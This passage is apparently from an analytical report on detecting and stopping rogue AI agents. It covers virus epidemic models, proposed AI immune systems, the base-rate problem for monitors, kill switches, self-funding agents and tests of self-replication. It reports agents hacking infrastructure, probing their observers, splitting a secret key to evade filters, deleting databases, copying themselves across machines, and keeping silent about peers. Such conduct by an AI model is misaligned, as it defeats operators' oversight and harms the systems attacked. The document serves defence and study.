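The first term is the rate of new infections, and the second is the rate of removals. Early in an outbreak, I/N is close to zero, so the infection grows if βk is larger than δ and dies out if it is smaller. The epidemic threshold is therefore β/δ = 1/k.

Suppose each infected computer connects to ten others and infects each of them at a rate of 0.02 a day, for a total of 0.2 new infections a day. If owners take four days on average to remove the virus, each infected computer infects 0.8 others, and the outbreak ends. If they take ten days, each one infects two others, and the virus spreads until about half of all computers have it. When each infected computer infects about one other, removing the virus slightly faster can therefore determine whether the outbreak ends or spreads.

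*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) provides some evidence for this. It reports that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold.

The simple model assumes that all computers have a similar number of connections, which is wrong for most real networks. Chakrabarti and colleagues derive a more general threshold. An infection dies out if β/δ is below 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix (a table of which computers connect to which). In a network of one server connected to 100 computers that have no other connections, the average number of connections is just under two, so the older formula predicts that a virus with a β/δ of 0.3 will die out. But λ is 10, so the threshold is 0.1 and the virus can persist. The server keeps reinfecting the other computers, which makes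 it the most important one to protect.

In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief and Massoulie reach a similar result for computers that become immune once cured. An outbreak that starts small stays small if the cure rate is high enough relative to λ.

### What lasted and what didn't

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without needing to infect other programs. In January 2003, the Slammer worm spread around the world within 15 minutes, according to CRN's *IBM Squashes Worms*. A laboratory that took 40 minutes to produce a cure would have been too late. Andreas Wespi, a manager at IBM's security laboratory in Zurich, said that only a "behavior-based approach" had a chance of detecting worms.

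Signatures also became much less useful as attackers automated their own work. Fortune's *To catch a cyberthief* (2009) reports that a malicious website could by then give every visitor a slightly different version of a program. Making a separate cure for each version was no longer practical.

| Part of the design | What became of it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Central collection of samples | Survived | One customer's infection can help protect the others |
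| Decoys | Survived, and spread to networks | Legitimate programs have little reason to touch them |
| Monitoring of behaviour | Became much more important | It can catch programs that nobody has analysed |
| Signatures | Survived as one layer among several | They are precise but can't keep up with new variants |
| Self/non-self as the only test | Failed for general use | Legitimate software changes too often |
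| Kill signals between computers | Gave way to central distribution | Mistaken signals could spread too |

IBM's Billy Goat is a network decoy that answers at many unused, unadvertised internet addresses, according to Newswise's *Squashing Worms on the Internet*. A worm that tries addresses at random will eventually contact one of these and reveal which computer it came from.

Security products now combine several methods. *Delivering Zero-Day Defenses with Symantec Endpoint Security* (Venkatesh, Banerjee and Campbell, 2019) recommends blocking known malware, allowing approved programs and isolating applications from the rest of the computer. The list of approved programs is a form of self/non-self discrimination in which an administrator defines self. Fortune describes such lists as too restrictive. This is true of an office worker's laptop but less true of a cash machine that runs the same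 few programs for years.

Morton Swimmer, who worked on the IBM system, later wrote in *Blended malware defence* (Swimmer, 2008) that self/non-self detection "has not worked particularly well" in computer security because it raises too many false alarms. A species can survive the occasional fatal mistake by one member's immune system, but a company can't accept such mistakes on its computers.

Swimmer preferred another idea from immunology, the danger model, in which foreign material triggers a full response only if injured cells also signal damage. A computer using this model would wait for two independent warnings, such as that a program is unfamiliar and that it has begun to overwrite documents. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate programs, and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only 0.01%. But requiring both warnings also lets more attacks through. If each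 detector independently catches 90% of attacks, both will catch only 81%.

Combining warnings from two detectors doesn't help if both react to the same fact, because they will then make the same mistakes. Swimmer thought earlier attempts to combine warnings had this problem. He wanted detectors to describe each event and its context precisely enough for a program to compare their reports, though companies wouldn't all have to use the same language. He also wanted the system open to every company, since no single vendor could cover all types of computer.

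### Defenders that act without a person

Chen and Robert (2004) concluded that only a comprehensive automated defence could contain fast worms, but that this might be too risky without more accurate detection. Researchers have since gone further and proposed software that plans its own response to an attack.

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes a design from a NATO research project between 2016 and 2020. The agent runs on the system it defends, such as a vehicle or an industrial robot. It observes the system, plans a response, negotiates with other defensive agents, carries out the plan while checking its effects, and learns from the result. Anti-virus software mostly detects and blocks malware, while this agent could also reinstall damaged programs, cut connections and bring the system back into service.

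Kott gives three reasons for letting the defensive agent work alone. There are too few human experts to defend every system. Good malware may cut or fake the connection to the people monitoring the system, so they may be unable to help. And an attacker who takes control of a moving car leaves no time to call anyone. These reasons are convincing for a vehicle but weaker for an office network with its own security staff, where a short interruption rarely hurts anyone.

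Kott accepts that a defensive agent might damage the system it should protect, by disabling important software or deleting data, and that nothing can guarantee it won't. He would weigh that risk against the losses from doing nothing. Suppose disconnecting a factory's control computer costs $50,000, and an unstopped attack would cost $1 million. Disconnecting the computer then makes sense whenever the probability of an attack is above 5%. But an agent that acted on every 5% suspicion would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and the factory's managers would probably switch it off, just as Kephart's users abandoned their anti-virus software.

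Kott doubts that a human supervisor could prevent such mistakes by stepping in, because attacks unfold too fast and involve too much data. He would have people set the agent's goals and limits beforehand, test it, and adjust it after watching what it does. This is reasonable for decisions that take seconds, but people could still be asked to approve slower, irreversible steps, such as wiping a computer that the agent has already disconnected.

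The agent also has some of the features that make a rogue agent hard to deal with. It hides from malware, protects itself against removal and may copy itself to another computer. Kott allows copying only under exceptional, clearly specified conditions, on friendly networks whose owners have authorised it, and therefore denies that the agent is a virus. The older idea of releasing worms to repair other people's machines has no such restriction. But an agent that hides from malware may also be hard for its owner to inspect, and another company's detectors could easily mistake it for an intruder. It would need the same controls as any other agent at the highest autonomy level, including separate logs and a stop function that it can't disable.

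## Building an immune system for AI agents

IBM's immune system could recognise a virus by its code, which a laboratory could extract and compare. A rogue AI agent has no distinctive code because it runs on the same weights as thousands of legitimate agents. Like them, it logs in, copies files and sends messages. It is rogue because its operator didn't authorise what it is doing, which a file scanner can't detect. Detecting it requires examining its behaviour with some knowledge of its task.

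Several groups have proposed immune systems for agents since 2025, but most of these systems have not been built. The designs differ in where the detectors are, who runs them and who decides which behaviour is acceptable.

### Yamakawa's AI Immune System

The most ambitious plan comes from Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo, who chairs a chapter of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) in Japan. The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* describes a network in which AI systems throughout society monitor one another and neutralise dangerous behaviour within 15 to 30 seconds. It has four layers:

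1. Edge sensors continuously check agents' activity logs and use of resources for anomalies.
2. Local guardians combine the sensors' signals and can act at once, for example by isolating a process or reducing its computing power.
3. Regional hubs deal with threats that need a wider view, and their monitors decide collectively.
4. A "global nervous net" combines patterns from all regions and updates the rules.

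Alarms travel up through the layers and instructions travel down. Six technologies, all with names of the chapter's own, would do the work.

| Technology | Purpose | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mutual Surveillance Protocol | Lets agents monitor each other and report anomalies | 1 |
| Dynamic Lineage Proof | Tracks where an agent's code came from and how it has changed | 1–2 |
| BEAD (Behavioral Embedding Anomaly Detection) | Converts behaviour into a list of numbers and flags agents far from the usual pattern | 1–2 |
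| Lightning BFT | Lets thousands of monitors agree on a decision in one to three seconds | 3 |
| Smart Treaty Hooks | Turn international agreements into programs that flag violations | 3–4 |
| HADS (Hierarchical Automated Decision System) | Escalates the response from dialogue to restriction, then isolation, then human judgement | All |

Byzantine fault tolerance (BFT) lets a group reach agreement even if some members send false information. Standard versions work as long as fewer than a third of the members do this, so a group of 1,000 monitors could tolerate 333 faulty ones. The rest will agree on a decision, but it will be wrong if they all misjudge the agent.

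The argument for the system is mainly about speed. *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* claims that an error can spread through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice it after ten minutes and can act only after thirty. Its main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Tens of thousands of agents joined within a week, and attacks and reputation manipulation spread faster than its operators could follow. This is good evidence that people are too slow to supervise such a platform by hand. It doesn't show that the proposed network would be fast enough, because the times given for each layer are design goals and the chapter reports no measurements.

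Under the chapter's roadmap, people gradually hand over control to the system. In 2026 and 2027, programs detect problems and recommend a response, but people decide. From 2027 to 2032, the system handles known threats by itself and people remain involved in new ones. By 2035 it would run almost autonomously and watch for catastrophic actions by humans as well as by AI. The roadmap requires trust at each stage before the next begins, but it doesn't set a threshold. An obvious threshold would be a maximum rate of false alarms, measured while people still make the decisions.

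The most contentious part of the plan is who decides what counts as deviant. Yamakawa's chapter predicts that standards humans impose on AI will fail, because models learn to recognise tests and exploit loopholes. Under a companion theory, Emergent Machine Ethics, the standards would develop from interactions among AI systems, while people tried to make them more likely to be acceptable to humans. Yamakawa argues that such standards would be stable because all agents have an interest in their own survival and in a stable society.

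The July attack is evidence against this. About 700 agents cooperated closely in breaking into Hugging Face, and by that group's standards, the agent that declined to join was the deviant. Not all of them put survival first, either. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes agents that planted tripwires to observe a presumed grader, although they understood that this could end their own runs, and one concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A standard built on an agent's interest in surviving would also be of little use to an operator who wants to switch that agent off. But people still define the standards in the first stage of the roadmap, so a network could use Yamakawa's detectors without adopting his theory of ethics.

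### The detection challenge

The only public test of the design so far has been a competition for edge sensors, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2026 and offered $3,000 in prizes. The plan in the chapter had up to three stages, all involving agents that assess insurance claims. In the first, the agents would collude openly, for instance by agreeing to inflate a claim by 20% and split the difference. In the second, they would collude through code words or timing. An optional third stage would cover cartels.

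The competition that opened in April had a simpler format, according to the chapter's launch announcement, *AI Immune System* (2026). Entrants wrote programs that labelled conversations between agents as harmful or harmless, with the harmful intent hidden in ordinary language. Cooperation that benefited everyone, including humans, counted as harmless, so a program couldn't succeed just by flagging agents that worked together.

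The host, bitgrit, banned commercial models and required entries to run on a single modest graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. These rules suit a sensor that has to run cheaply in many places, but they exclude the strongest available monitors. The organisers planned to announce the winners on 30 June. They don't appear to have published any scores, so there seems to be no public detection rate even for the outermost layer.

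A good score would also leave a lot untested, because the entrants saw only what agents wrote to each other. Such a program would have had plenty of material in July, from the 70,000 messages and files on the agents' board, but an agent that acts alone may not write any messages for it to examine.

### A national programme and a defence inside each agent

In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) argues that the United States should fund "defensive AI" as a third part of its AI policy, alongside export controls on chips and developers' own safeguards. These models would learn what normal activity looks like in a particular system, as well as known patterns of attack, and respond to deviations. A model in a power grid could detect unexpected code running at a substation. Another, in a laboratory that makes DNA to order, could stop production when a sequence resembles part of a dangerous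 pathogen. A third would look for fake images and coordinated bots.

Nouri's detectors run on the systems that need protection, so they work without access to the agent or cooperation from its operator. A utility can install one on its own network right away. Their drawback is that they detect an agent only when it reaches those systems.

Nouri asks the government to pay for research, set standards and test the products, help small utilities and schools to use them, involve the engineers who run the systems, and protect the defensive models against tampering. To show that such research works, he cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US military research agency DARPA. In the final round, teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and patched 43, according to MeriTalk. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks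 pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced that the systems would be available as open source. These results are impressive, but an immune system has to recognise a rogue agent, which is a different task from repairing software to close routes the agent might use.

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, put the defence inside the agent. They worry mostly about outsiders hijacking agents, for example by planting false records in an agent's memory or hiding instructions in a tool's description. They cite an attack in which three planted memory records controlled an agent's choice of tools more than 70% of the time. A firewall can't easily stop this, because the hijacked agent uses tools it is allowed to use.

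Their design has six layers, from a hardware-backed identity at the bottom to a network of agents at the top that share defences, which they call vaccines. A vaccine can be a simple rule, such as a list of permitted tools. It can also alter the model's internal calculations. One method compares the model's internal state on harmful and harmless requests and derives a steering vector, s, from the difference. The vaccine then adjusts the state h at one layer of the model as it runs, with strength α:

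> h ← h + αs

This is meant to push the model away from harmful reasoning without retraining it. Before releasing a vaccine, the system tests it on a collection of legitimate actions and calculates what Shen and colleagues call the autoimmunity rate:

> autoimmunity rate = legitimate actions blocked / legitimate actions tested

The vaccine passes if the rate is below a threshold, typically 1% to 5%. The procedure resembles negative selection, except that it discards faulty vaccines rather than faulty detectors.

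Shen and colleagues also add vaccination to the kind of epidemic model that IBM's researchers had applied to computer viruses. An outbreak shrinks once the vulnerable share of agents falls below the recovery rate divided by the infection rate. If the recovery rate is 0.5 an hour and the infection rate is 2 an hour, fewer than a quarter of agents can be vulnerable if the outbreak is to shrink, so the network would have to protect more than three quarters of them. The full model needs some repair, because agents whose vaccine wears off drop out of the equations instead of becoming vulnerable again.

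Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their paper is a blueprint and they have run no large-scale experiments. A bigger limitation for stopping rogue agents is that the defence protects the agent itself. It should help an honest operator whose agent is attacked, but a hostile operator would leave it out or use it to resist interference. Shen and colleagues also concede that an immunised agent with bad values might put its own preservation above human welfare.

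### Proposals since the summer of 2026

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), published a few days before agents broke into Hugging Face, calls for an EU strategy to monitor agents in real time. It also calls for Europe to invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. That dependence matters for an immune system because a country whose monitors all run on a foreign company's model could lose them if the company withdrew access.

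In October the security company Kaspersky published guidelines that apply its "Cyber Immunity" approach to agents. IT-Online's *Kaspersky issues guidelines on securing AI agents* (2026) lists the main principles: distrust the model and all outside data by default, use few trusted components, isolate agents from one another, and block every interaction that no policy allows. These are sensible permission and isolation measures that any careful operator needs, but they have little to do with immunity apart from the name. Kaspersky also recommends adding detection.

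In *on the loose*, Dean Ball responds to the July attack by proposing persistent identifiers, which would let a network recognise past offenders without analysing their behaviour. He also suggests possibly blocking every self-sovereign agent that runs on the same model as an offender. He thinks AI agents will soon do most AI research, and that such blocks would encourage them to align their successors well. But the blocks would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and a competitor could try to get a model blocked by making copies of it misbehave. Ball thinks the threshold for such a block would have to be much higher than one crime.

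Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue more broadly for working on the environment that agents share. They point out that agents that behave well individually may not behave well as a group, and that some agents will always behave badly. If those agents gain from ignoring the rules, the others are at a disadvantage. A detector that catches offenders but lets them keep their gains would therefore solve only part of the problem.

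| Proposal | Where the defence sits | Who would run it | What anyone has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Immune System | Throughout a shared network | AI monitors, with people in charge at first | Sensors for hidden intent in conversations, without published scores |
| Nouri's defensive AI | On the systems that need protection | Utilities, laboratories and platforms, with public support | Related tools for fraud, phishing and software flaws |
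| Shen and colleagues' design | Inside each agent | The agent and its operator | Nothing at large scale |
| Ball's identifiers | At the services agents deal with | An organisation that may not exist yet | Nothing |

### One agent, from baseline to shared memory

Suppose the wholesaler with the overnight invoice agent has joined a shared network. One night the agent follows instructions hidden in a customer's email. It finds a forgotten key to a delivery company's file storage and begins copying address lists through a gap that a recent change left in the firewall.

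The network first needs a baseline for the agent's normal behavior. It can learn one from the agent's own history or from similar agents elsewhere, or it can use the agent's written permissions. Learning takes weeks of logs and an identifier that ties them to this agent. For example, an agent might normally read about 200 invoices a night, with a standard deviation of 20, and connect to three services. If it reads 210 invoices and connects to four services one night, the invoice count is normal but the fourth service is unusual. A list of permitted services would have revealed the extra connection without any learning, so written permissions are the better baseline for an agent with such a narrow job.

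Learned baselines have a good record in banking, where, as Nouri notes, models flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. But a card payment consists of an amount, a place, a time and a few other details. An agent's work varies much more, and there is less evidence that the method works for agents.

A detector at the wholesaler can check whether the agent is doing what it is supposed to do. The delivery company's detector can register only that a valid key has arrived from an unfamiliar address, but it still works if the agent has disabled the wholesaler's controls. Ideally both companies have one. The detectors should monitor what the agent does rather than search for particular text. The OpenAI agent that published a secret key on GitHub had split it into pieces to evade security controls, according to ITWeb, so a filter looking for the whole key would have found nothing.

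Few detectors have a published success rate. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, but all of them were clearly dangerous. Detectors are hard to test against rogue behaviour in real deployments because there are so few examples. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which ITWeb describes, has recorded 30 incidents since 2022. A detector that caught all 30 could still miss nearly 10% of similar incidents, at the usual 95% confidence level, so 30 incidents are too few to support a claim of 99% detection.

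Somebody then has to confirm the alarm, and finding a person at two in the morning may take half an hour. Polling more monitors is faster but adds little evidence if they all read the same log. A decoy gives better evidence. If the delivery company has planted a fake address list that no legitimate job requires, an agent that copies it has almost certainly gone wrong. Decoys worked well against viruses and worms, but a capable agent might recognise one. The July agents tried hard to find out how OpenAI was observing them.

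IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by WanAware, a vendor of monitoring software, in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could detect rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes.

Isolating an agent within 15 to 30 seconds may be too slow to prevent damage. *Containing AI agents of chaos*, by Vallas, describes an agent in the PocketOS incident that found an overly powerful credential in an unrelated file and erased a company's customer database and backups in nine seconds. Vallas works for Goldilock Secure, a security company that promotes an "air gap on demand", a quick physical disconnection once software raises an alarm. Delaying deletions by a minute would be a cheaper remedy, since the check would finish first.

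Copied data can't be recovered, so in the wholesaler's case the network should suspend the agent's access on the first credible alarm, before anyone investigates. If the alarm is false, some reminders go out late. Suspending access requires a control that the agent can't disable and an advance agreement on who may use it.

Finally, the network should help its other members. In Shen and colleagues' format, a warning includes a signature of the threat, the defence, a version number, an expiry date and proof of its origin. The expiry date is useful because old warnings cause false alarms. The signature is a hash, a short code calculated from the threat's pattern, and changing one character of the pattern typically changes the whole hash. The same weakness ruined virus signatures, and agents make it worse. According to ITWeb, Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents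 automatically rebuilt their malware whenever security software detected it.

The network would do better to share evidence that is harder to change, such as the stolen key and the address that received the files. Such evidence linked OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's in July. Companies already exchange these details about ordinary attacks, so this part of the design needs the least invention.

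### A hundred rogue sessions in ten million

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms when rogue agents are rare. Suppose a network monitors 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are rogue, and its detector flags 99% of the rogue sessions and only 0.1% of the legitimate ones. Each day it would flag 99 rogue sessions and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
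|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the network needs about 105 reviewers a day working eight-hour shifts. They will dismiss nearly every alarm, and after a few weeks they will probably dismiss some real ones too.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch only one more rogue session a day, while halving the false positive rate would prevent 5,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. The 1% to 5% that Shen and colleagues would tolerate is far too high for a system that acts by itself. Their rate also applies to each action rather than each session. If every legitimate action has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, about a third of legitimate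 sessions with 40 actions will be blocked at least once.

A second check can help a lot. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 94 rogue sessions and 100 legitimate ones remain flagged, so almost half of the confirmed alarms are real. But if both checks are triggered by the same unusual but legitimate activity, such as an annual stock-take, the second might confirm 20% of the false alarms, leaving 2,000.

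The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. If the network pauses each flagged session for one minute, a company that runs 10,000 sessions a day has about ten pauses and might not notice. If the network instead revokes the agent's credentials and warns every other member, about ten of that company's agents lose access every day. The first alarm should therefore trigger only a brief, reversible response.

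The detector's alarms are also much more likely to be correct where rogue behaviour is common. If one session in 100 is rogue, running the same detector on 10,000 sessions gives 99 true alarms and about ten false ones. In OpenAI's test in July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents reached the message board. Developers' own tests of dangerous abilities are therefore the best place to start, and monitoring everybody's agents is the worst.

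### Whether agents have a normal behaviour to depart from

Agents change whenever a developer updates the model, an operator adds a tool or a user clicks "don't ask again", so a baseline of normal behavior may be useless two months later. Self/non-self detection failed for ordinary software for the same reason, and agents are even less predictable because the same request can lead to different actions.

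The usual reply is to keep updating the baseline, but this creates a new weakness. An attacker who increases the amount of data an agent copies by 2% a day will double it in 35 days, and no single day will look unusual. Combining the learned baseline with fixed limits, such as a maximum amount of data or a list of permitted services, can prevent this.

That works for an invoice agent, but less well for a general assistant that both books flights and rewrites databases, because any limits loose enough for its legitimate work leave room for a lot of harm. The objection is valid for general agents, and the best response is probably to split their work among several agents with narrower permissions.

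### Attacks through the immune system itself

An attacker might turn the network against its members instead of evading it. It could send a competitor's agent a document that makes the agent behave oddly enough to trigger an alarm, file false reports, or distribute a "vaccine" that blocks a rival's software. Shen and colleagues recognise that agents could spread malicious vaccines, and they would require a signature that proves each vaccine's origin. But a signature does not show whether the vaccine is safe, and an attacker may have taken over the sender.

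Members could test each vaccine on their own legitimate agents before installing it, as IBM's customers could test a cure. The network could also require evidence from two companies before it warns everyone, and give an accused operator a quick way to appeal. These precautions take time, so they are better suited to warnings sent to other members than to the first local pause.

Monitors can also fail together. The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter argues that deceiving a whole network becomes exponentially harder as it grows. That holds only if the monitors are independent, like Forrest and colleagues' random detectors. Ten monitors with the same model and instructions may be little harder to deceive than one. Monitors from different developers would be more independent, but their models learn from much of the same text.

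Monitors might side with the agents they are supposed to watch. In July some agents refused to take part in what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to War on the Rocks, but none of them alerted a human. That is a bad sign for a system in which agents report each other, though not a conclusive one, because nobody had asked those agents to monitor anything and they were all working on the same kind of task. A dedicated monitor would have different instructions and no stake in the result. Designers could test how much that helps by planting known cases of rogue behaviour and counting how many the monitors report. The same test would also show whether anyone had taken control of the monitors.

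### Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can monitor advanced AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that people can't fully explain, predict or control sufficiently advanced AI. According to a summary by the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, he concludes in a 2024 paper that even AI monitors can't monitor such systems accurately, mainly because nobody can predict which abilities a system will develop. If he is right, an immune system will fail against the agents that people fear most.

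Yamakawa accepts most of this but replies that the network only has to detect what an agent does and react quickly, not predict its abilities, and that an AI monitor can work as fast as the agent it watches. He also thinks an imperfect defence is far better than none. The body's immune system misses some cancers and occasionally attacks healthy tissue, but people still need it.

The reply works for agents that misbehave visibly, as all the agents in the known incidents did. The tool that raised the alert at OpenAI in June detected that the agents were scanning the network, which didn't require understanding their abilities.

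A digital immune system is much weaker against an agent that behaves well until it can do irreversible damage, because any response may then come too late. The chapter proposes redundancy and giving the monitors more resources than the agents. The redundancy depends on the monitors being independent, and somebody would have to pay for the extra resources indefinitely.

An imperfect defence can also be worse than none. It costs money that operators could spend on narrowing agents' permissions, it interrupts legitimate work, and it may persuade people to give agents more freedom. If a network catches 80% of rogue agents but its members then run ten times as many agents unsupervised, twice as many rogue agents will get through. Yamakawa's argument therefore holds only if operators keep the existing limits in place when they add the network.

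### Privacy, and authority over other people's machines

A network that checks agents' behaviour collects a lot of information about the people they work for. The invoice agent's logs record who owes the wholesaler money, and a personal assistant's logs might include medical letters. Yamakawa's plan would add a registry of agents with a history of each one's trustworthiness. It would eventually extend monitoring to people who use AI to do catastrophic harm, and a government could use the same network to find its critics.

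Sensors could reduce the privacy risk by analysing logs on the operator's machines and sending only the alarm and a few details. Nouri considers such built-in privacy protection essential because defensive models take in sensitive data. But a remote monitor can't confirm an alarm without some context, so more privacy means more false alarms or slower decisions. A reasonable compromise would be to share stolen keys and hostile addresses routinely, but full logs only with the operator's consent or a court order.

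The network also has no general right to interfere with a machine that belongs to someone else. In the US, a monitor that broke into a stranger's computer to stop a rogue agent would risk breaking the same hacking law as the agent. Smart Treaty Hooks don't solve this, because they can only enforce agreements that governments have already made. Members can permit interference with their own machines by contract, and each can block traffic at its own boundary. How much these measures achieve depends on who controls the agent.

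| Test case | Where the network can put detectors | What it can do without new legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deployed agent oversteps its permissions | With the operator and the services the agent uses | Pause the agent, if the operator has agreed |
| 2. Agent escapes a developer's test | Inside the developer's systems and at the victims | Alert the developer, and pause the test if the developer has agreed |
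| 3. Hostile operator, open-weight model | At the victims, and at a hosting company that takes part | Block the agent and warn others |
| 4. Self-sovereign agent | At hosts, payment companies and victims | Refuse service, one company at a time |

A shared network mainly saves time in dealing with the deployed agent and the escaped one. A hostile operator won't install a sensor, and can test an agent against the network's published defences before using it. A self-sovereign agent could apply to become a monitor, unless the network admits only agents with a responsible owner. In these last two cases, the network can warn the next victim, but the agent keeps running until somebody with power over its computer, money or connection cuts it off.

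## Stopping an agent that its operator no longer controls

An operator who wants to stop an agent usually knows where it runs and has the passwords. If the operator is hostile, outsiders have to stop the agent, and the operator will restart it afterwards. Outsiders also have to stop a self-sovereign agent, because it has no operator.

Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, names three requirements for shutting down a rogue AI agent in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*. Somebody has to trace the harmful act to the agent, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and have a way to force that hardware off.

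### Tracing, finding and forcing

Tracing the July attack to OpenAI took nine days, even with two willing companies comparing evidence. A hostile operator would try to mislead investigators. A government that mistook a rogue agent for a foreign military's hackers might retaliate against a country that had no part in the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

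Joseph lists several ways an agent's hardware could be out of reach. The agent could run in a foreign data centre where the US has no practical power, on an anonymous server paid for in cryptocurrency, or on a decentralised platform with no responsible party. It could also run on a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers, or on "servers in a shed" connected through Tor, which hides its users' addresses.

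These hiding places need different remedies. Investigators may easily find a foreign data centre but be unable to compel its owner to shut the agent down. A shed is hard to find, but the police can unplug the servers once they get there. A botnet is hard both to find and to shut down, because it may include thousands of machines whose owners have done nothing wrong and don't know the agent is running on them.

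Even when the hardware has been located, there is no general off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. It can stop a single request or every agent on a company's account, but only for companies that have installed it. Under a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, AI chips would need a valid licence to run, so the authorities could disable a chip, wherever it was, by letting its licence lapse. But countries with access to such chips would have to agree on the mechanism, engineers would have to harden it against tampering, and chips already sold would keep working without a licence.

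### How a self-sovereign agent would support itself

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains what an agent would need to survive without an operator. It describes four levels of independence, which are separate from Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy.

| Level of independence | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
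| 2 | Earn enough to pay its own costs | Its host shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3 | Rent new machines and set up copies of itself | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Change its tactics and code as conditions change | The same, but the agent adapts to the countermeasures |

The agent pays its own way when its expected revenue, E[R], covers its costs over the same period:

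> E[R] ≥ C(model use) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would have about $32 left each week. The margin is thin and the evidence is weak, since the income figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder and the cost figure comes from the company that develops and sells the model.

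Other evidence suggests that agents would find it difficult to earn a steady income. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. That score dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In a version of the paper dated 16 March 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that agents could already cover their costs on a range of tasks, although the tests set one isolated task at a time. They also named identity checks and bans on automated accounts as serious obstacles. In the more cautious version of 13 April, they stressed how little evidence there is of agents supporting themselves for long.

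The agent could spend its income through a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the secret key can use without proof of identity. Some companies already sell computing power and access to AI models for cryptocurrency, so the agent could rent a new machine, send its code, memory and keys there, and start a copy of itself. It would adapt by tracking its profits and bans, testing changes to its methods, and reversing those that failed. Adaptation is probably the least developed of these abilities, because agents that modify themselves often break things that used to work.

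Nobody has publicly shown an agent that earns income, copies itself and adapts over a long period without help, but some existing agents come close to parts of this. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to fund themselves and create successors. Qu and colleagues consider such systems fragile because most have a single source of income, usually novelty tokens.

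The first such agents may not be entirely ownerless. Qu and colleagues expect early designs to send part of the profits to the person who built them, because few people would pay to launch an agent that gave them nothing. Investigators could follow these payments to someone they can arrest or sue.

### What tests of copying have found

The most detailed evidence on copying comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The researchers told agents to break into a particular server and set up a working AI model on it. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests, and excluded runs in which the model refused the task.

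| Model | Weights | Refusals | Success in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 77 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 11 of 59 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. A model's refusals offer little protection against a hostile operator, who can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less often.

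In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India, in that order. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment.

The targets were very easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, the agents knew which machine to attack, and all the machines were powerful enough to run the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would attract attention.

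The success rate also fell as the larger Qwen model spread, to 9% for the second break-in and 6% for the third. At 9%, a copy would need about 11 attempts on average to produce one successor, and somebody could notice it each time it failed. Palisade's public simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, but it assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers call this figure an upper limit rather than a realistic estimate.

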